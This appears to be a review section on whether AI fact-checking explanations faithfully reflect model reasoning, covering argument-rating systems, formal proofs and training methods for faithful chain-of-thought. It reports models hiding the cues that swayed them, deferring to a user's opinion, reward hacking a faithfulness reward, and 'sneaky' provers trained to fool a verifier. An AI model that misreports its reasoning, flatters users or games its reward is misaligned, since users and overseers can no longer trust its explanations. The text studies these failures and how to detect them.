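The system also has a third verdict, "uncertain", for claims whose strength falls between two thresholds. This is useful when evidence is incomplete or conflicting, but the formula doesn't distinguish the two. Two opposing arguments with a strength of 0.9 each cancel out and leave the claim at 0.5, as do two with a strength of 0.05. A reader has to look at the chain to see whether there is strong evidence on both sides or hardly any on either.

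The training rewards ratings that produce the right verdict, whether or not they describe the arguments accurately. This creates a new risk. Because the rating model reads the claim together with each argument, it could learn to recognise true claims and give high ratings to whatever supports them, much as ProoFVer may have learned to write relations that fit its guess. The researchers propose penalising the model for rating paraphrases of an argument differently and for ranking weaker arguments above stronger ones. These penalties would make this shortcut harder to learn but would not rule it out. For example, a model that rated every supporting argument highly would also rate paraphrases consistently.

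### The judgements that the rule starts from

All these designs, not just ArgLLMs, are open to the objection that a fixed rule leaves its starting scores unexplained. Entailer's tree, for example, doesn't show why the model gave a leaf a score of 0.97. The model may also have written the premises to suit a conclusion.

In one of Entailer's failures, the model supported the wrong answer that plants grow closer together in a desert with the premise that "plants are forced to grow closer together to conserve water" as water becomes scarce. The inference is fine, but the premise is false, and the model seems to have generated it only to support the hypothesis. The same model then rated the premise as true. In another 20% of the failures, one premise nearly repeated the hypothesis, so the proof added little to the model's direct judgement of the hypothesis.

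Defenders reply that the chain still explains the calculation faithfully, which ordinary written reasons cannot guarantee. Freedman and colleagues also consider the strength of an argument partly subjective, so they prefer to judge the ratings by the accuracy of the resulting verdicts. That is a weak defence against this objection, because ratings that merely encode the model's guess would pass the same test.

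The objection that premises are written to suit a conclusion is weaker here, because Entailer writes proofs for every option and ArgLLMs write arguments for both sides, so neither starts from a single conclusion. The result can still be biased if the model writes better arguments for the side it favours or rates them more generously. Using a different model for the ratings, as Ng and colleagues did, gives some protection against biased ratings, though two models can share the same misconception. In one of their examples, GPT-4o mini rated two of the small models' apparently invented arguments at only 0.05.

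The most persuasive reply is that the remaining judgements can be small enough for a reader to check, and how the model arrived at a judgement matters less if a reader can confirm it. In the Anne Rice proof, the reader only has to accept that New Jersey and New Orleans are different places and that the evidence gives her birthplace correctly. People who checked the premises in Entailer's proofs of correct answers judged about 90% of them correct, and nearly all the rest were vague rather than false.

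A rating such as 0.85 is much harder to check. The argument for the Kepler claim is that his works were once controversial, which is relevant but doesn't entail that Spain banned them. The argument against it begins by noting a lack of access to precise historical records. This is a reason for doubt but doesn't show that the ban never happened, yet the model gave the argument a strength of 0.70. The prompt asked for one number to cover both how true an argument is and how well it bears on the claim, so a reader can't tell which the 0.70 reflects. The result is calculated exactly, but it depends on the difference between two vague ratings.

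### Valid proofs of the wrong claim

Systems that translate a claim into formal logic face a related problem, because a language model may translate the claim incorrectly. A program that checks proofs guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the formulas it received. In the windmill case, a model could turn "a windmill could run until it falls apart without repaying its energy" into a formula about all windmills, and the program would then produce a valid refutation of a claim that nobody made. Kekatos and colleagues call such a result a "confidently wrong certificate". They consider it worse than having no proof, because a formal proof can survive scrutiny that a bare verdict would not. They found a study that measured such translation errors in legal reasoning but none that measured them in fact-checking.

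The risk is smaller when claims leave little room for interpretation, as with sums of money and dates, which formulas capture well. The survey describes VeriFin, which uses a solver for logical and arithmetical constraints to check numerical claims about companies against their filed accounts. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. These figures don't show how many correct claims VeriFin rejected. Claims that are true but misleading are at the other extreme, because a logically sound proof can confirm every word and still leave readers with a false impression.

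A proof can also be valid even if the system missed relevant evidence. If the search for the windmill claim had missed the passage about badly placed windmills, the chain could still have led from the remaining facts to "false" without a visible gap. Kekatos and colleagues suggest that systems should state which sources they searched and up to what date, and that a separate program should check that they considered every relevant document in those sources. This would not cover the whole web, but readers could see what the proof had not taken into account.

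## Can a model be trained to report the reasons behind its verdict?

Training can make a model's explanations much more likely to mention that a planted cue changed its answer. It has improved the faithfulness of explanations for ordinary factual answers much less, and a gain on one test of faithfulness does not always carry over to another. Training can't guarantee a faithful explanation, unlike systems that calculate the verdict from an evidence chain.

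### Rewarding explanations that predict other answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model to write reasoning from which a second model can predict its answers to altered questions. Suppose that a model has to judge the false claim that the Hubble Space Telescope went into space in 1992, and that the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the claim is true. The example is invented, but the professor's opinion is one of their cues. Training has five steps:

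1. The researchers pair the question with an altered version, which here is the same question without the professor's opinion.
2. The model answers both. Suppose it answers "true" with the opinion and "false" without it.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the first answer and its reasoning, and predicts the answer to the altered question. If the reasoning mentions only that the telescope dates from the early 1990s, the simulator will probably predict "true". That is wrong, so the reasoning counts as unfaithful.
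4. The model rewrites its reasoning, under instructions to state the cue's influence openly. The new version might give the launch year as 1990 and then defer to the professor. The simulator now correctly predicts "false", so this version counts as faithful. The model gets up to ten attempts.
5. Training makes the faithful version more likely and the unfaithful one less likely. The steps then repeat with the updated model, for up to six rounds.

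The training discourages the model from hiding its deference to the professor, but not from deferring. In one test, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and added that they thought it wasn't. The trained model first argued that eating it was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

A model that always blamed the cue would be no more informative than one that never did. Hase and Potts therefore use a score that is high only if the simulator avoids both kinds of error:

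score = √(share of real influences detected × share of unaffected answers recognised as unaffected)

For gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight OpenAI model, this score rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On the set that tested entailment between sentences, the simulator detected 12% of the cues' effects before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. Prompting for faithful reasoning worked less well. For a large Qwen model, the best prompt scored 25 points lower than training.

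The improvement extended to cues the model had not seen in training, but hardly to cues that argue against an option, such as a fake comment marking it as incorrect. The large Qwen model's score rose only from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an option. Every question had only two options, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. The model therefore seems to have learned to report certain kinds of cue rather than influence in general. This matters for fact-checking, where a model often sees warnings that a post is misleading or a source unreliable.

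Hase and Potts also tried the method without cues, altering the question by, for example, asking about a different mineral or replacing "most" with "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, it rose as much for a simulator that saw the answers without the reasoning, so the model's answers had become more consistent but its reasoning was no more informative. On MMLU, the dataset that depends most on factual knowledge, accuracy did not improve.

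The researchers suggest that the method suits tasks based on a skill better than tasks based on specific knowledge. That seems right, because a model's reasons for dating Hubble to 1990 reveal little about the date it would give for another telescope. The training also usually lowered the model's accuracy by one or two points. It included no reward for correct answers, and adding one might have prevented the drop.

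The reward is higher for reasoning that predicts the model's answers, whether or not the reasoning causes them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead tries to make the reasoning cause the answer. It trains models so that the information behind an answer passes through the written reasoning rather than directly from the prompt. This would make the explanation more faithful by changing how the model reaches its verdict.

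### Training a model to describe its own internals

In Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, the answer key comes from experiments on the model itself. The researchers measure something about a model's internal workings, then train a copy of the model to state the result in words. They did this for three kinds of question:

- What does a pattern of internal activity represent? If it occurs with Tokyo, New York and Paris, a good description is "city names".
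- What happens when part of the internal activity changes? A model continues "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replaced some of its activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed, for example to "Italy".
- What happens when part of the prompt is missing? They added a hint such as "Hint: B" to exam questions and recorded whether the model's answer changed without it.

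The table shows how often the prediction was exactly right for the last two questions, when the model under study was Qwen3-8B:

| Model making the prediction | Internal activity changed | Hint removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |

About half of the answers depended on the hint, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

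Li and colleagues argue that a model has privileged access to its own workings, because the trained Qwen model predicted its own behaviour better than Llama predicted it. But the advantage may come more from similarity than from self-knowledge. In their study of Llama 3.1 8B, the closely related Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1's patterns of activity just as well as Llama 3.1 did.

A description of this kind could identify which evidence mattered to a factual verdict. For the claim that Anne Rice was born in New Jersey, one description might be that the verdict would change from "refuted" to "not enough information" without the sentence about New Orleans. Another might be that changing the model's internal activity at "New Orleans" to the activity for "New Jersey" would produce "supported". An experimenter can test both of these causal statements, but they would not show that the verdict was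 right. The experiments used short factual completions and multiple-choice questions, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for verdicts based on several documents.

The descriptions can also be wrong, as 17% of the predictions about hints were. A user could check the effect of a hint or document more reliably by deleting it and running the model again, which takes about as much work as asking for a prediction. The training is more useful for internal measurements, which need special access and take a lot of work. Even there, Li and colleagues advise checking the descriptions against direct measurements when the stakes are high.

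Another limitation is that the model being studied stays fixed while a retrained copy describes it. If developers also used the copy to give verdicts, its internal workings would not exactly match the ones it had learned to describe, because retraining changed them.

### Rewarding reasoning that fits the documents

Rewarding search agents for correct answers did not make their citations more faithful in Khan and Bhuyan's experiment. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, add rewards for the reasoning. Their agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, writes a thought, searches, reads the results, and repeats this until it can answer. In the full version, its reward is

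reward = correct answer + 0.05 × reasoning fits the documents + 0.02 × answer appears in the reasoning

A separate 14-billion-parameter model judges whether each thought properly uses the documents just retrieved. A simple text comparison checks whether the last thought contains the answer.

Zhou and colleagues call both qualities faithfulness, but they mean textual support, as in work on summarisation. An agent that could already answer correctly without searching could earn the full reward by finding and summarising a page that confirms the answer, even if the page had no influence on it.

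Accuracy rose slightly. Averaged over seven sets of questions, it went from 43.1% to 44.7% when the researchers added only the reward for fitting the documents, and to 44.5% with both rewards. They conclude that more faithful reasoning leads to more accurate answers. The results for the individual datasets, with only the first reward added, don't fit that explanation well:

| Questions | Change in how often reasoning fits the documents (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
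|---|---|---|
| NQ | +17.1 | +0.4 |
| PopQA | +12.4 | +1.3 |
| HotpotQA | +10.4 | +0.8 |
| Bamboogle | +9.3 | +3.1 |
| TriviaQA | +7.6 | +0.9 |
| MuSiQue | +4.8 | +0.5 |
| 2Wiki | +0.5 | +4.2 |

Accuracy improved most on 2Wiki, where the reasoning fitted the documents hardly any better than before. On NQ the reverse happened.

The gains in the middle column may also be overstated, because the 14-billion-parameter model that gave the reward also did the scoring. It agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples, but those came from an agent that had not been trained with its reward. Signs of this problem appeared when the researchers applied the reward from the beginning of training. The reasoning then fitted the documents 77% of the time, compared with 70% when they introduced the reward later, but accuracy was only 43.3%. Zhou and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, which means raising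 the score without achieving what it was meant to measure.

### Turning the computation into words

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, leave the model unchanged and try to detect unfaithful reasoning from its internal activity. They use the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to write. If h is the state at one layer, J is the average effect of that layer on the last one, and W converts the last layer's state into a score for every word, then

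word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The researchers took questions for which they had both faithful and unfaithful reasoning, and looked for words that distinguished the two. On one dataset, internal states during faithful reasoning were more strongly associated with words such as "text", "provided" and "assess". A simple classifier then labelled new examples as faithful or unfaithful based on how strongly the internal states were associated with such words at each layer and stage of the reasoning.

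Its balanced accuracy averaged about 74% over five datasets, compared with about 65% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. It did best on reasoning influenced by misleading hints (85% to 88%) and worst on hard biomedical questions (62% to 64%).

The method did much better than language models that judged the reasoning by reading it, but those judges were small and surprisingly poor. In the dataset with hints, reasoning counts as faithful if it states that the model relied on the hint. A competent reader should usually be able to see whether it does, but the two judges scored only 58% and 43%.

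A more serious problem is that the internal states mostly come from models that didn't write the reasoning. Ten models wrote the reasoning in the dataset with hints, and four others, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the rest. Wang and colleagues fed this text into two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and examined their internal states. How one model processes another's text can't show how the original model reached its answer. The classifier may still be useful for screening explanations. To show that it traces how unfaithful reasoning develops, the researchers would need to test it on reasoning written by the model whose internal states they examine.

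The labels for four of the five datasets are also uncertain, because they come from experts who read the reasoning. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, readers can't see how a model reached its answer.

### Training answers that a weaker model can check

Prover-verifier games train a model to write solutions that are easy to check, but these solutions need not report how the model found the answer. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to school arithmetic. A large model, the prover, earns rewards for convincing a much smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays the helpful role and with wrong ones when it plays the sneaky role. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and the two models train in alternating rounds. As the verifier becomes harder to fool, the helpful prover has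 to write solutions that pass a stricter check.

Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. With the game, people judged solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, they judged them as accurately as the solutions the model had written before training, although the model now solved many more problems.

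The model trained in the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to find correct answers. A translator then rewrites each solution in a form that the verifier can check, while keeping the solver's answer. On school arithmetic, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. Their version of the original game reached only 22.3%, though they say this may be partly because its prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

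Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which happened 99.8% of the time. This measure does not test whether the steps match. The translator receives a finished answer and writes a proof to fit it, so its text could be a post-hoc rationalisation. That would matter little on Fok and Weld's view, and Kirchner and colleagues likewise aim for solutions that people can check rather than an account of the model's reasoning.

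Neither experiment involved factual claims. A small verifier, like a human reader, often can't spot a false claim from the text alone, so a game for fact-checking would need to give the verifier access to evidence.

### Does a gain on one test carry over to others?

A model can improve on the test used in its training without becoming more faithful in general. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* by training models on one measure of faithfulness and testing them on others. Each model wrote several reasoning traces per question, and the researchers trained it to imitate the trace that scored highest on the chosen measure. In some versions, they also trained it to avoid the lowest-scoring trace.

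They used Tutek and colleagues' method of removing facts from a model's memory, along with four ways of altering the written reasoning: cutting it short, rewording it, replacing it with filler and adding a mistake. A further measure, used only for testing, checked whether the same words in the question influenced both the reasoning and the answer. The experiments covered three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on school science and one on logic.

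| Measure used in training | Measure used in testing | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| An alteration of the text | Removing facts from memory | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Removing facts from memory | The measures based on text | 47 of 55 (85%) |
| An alteration of the text | A different alteration | 96 of 144 (67%) |

If training on one measure had only random effects on the others, about half the cases would improve. The first two rows are therefore fairly good evidence that gains can carry over, even between very different tests. Training did not reduce accuracy on average, and on the science questions it raised accuracy by 6 to 8 points.

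But the gains were small. The memory test measures the share of reasoning steps whose removal changes the answer. On the science questions, training with filler text raised this share by four percentage points, and training on the memory test itself raised it by only about five. The cases are also not independent, because the same three models appear in all of them.

Some measures conflicted. A model that relies on its written reasoning should change its answer when someone adds a mistake to that reasoning, but not when someone merely rewords it. Training on added mistakes worsened the rewording result in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this training makes the model sensitive to any change, even a harmless one.

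Combining separately trained models had a similar effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers merged one version trained on shortened reasoning with another trained on filler. The score for shortened reasoning rose from 0.12 to 0.38 and the score for filler from 0.15 to 0.38, but the result for rewording moved further from its ideal value of zero. Part of the increase may reflect confidence rather than faithfulness, because these scores measure how much the probability of the answer falls after the alteration, and that probability can fall further when the model starts out more confident.

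Hase and Potts also found that training on planted cues helped with new cues and new datasets but not with ordinary altered questions. Training on ordinary altered questions did not help with cues either. Sun and colleagues left out cue tests because the results depend on how researchers judge whether a model has acknowledged the cue. Neither study shows whether a model that learns to admit the influence of cues also does better when researchers remove facts from its memory.

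Sun and colleagues point out that their experiment shows how far the measures agree, not whether any is valid, so even a model that improved on every measure might not be faithful. Developers can at least keep some tests out of training. For example, if they train a fact-checking model to report when a user's opinion influenced its verdict, they could attribute the same claim to different politicians and check whether the model also reports when the politician's name influenced its verdict.
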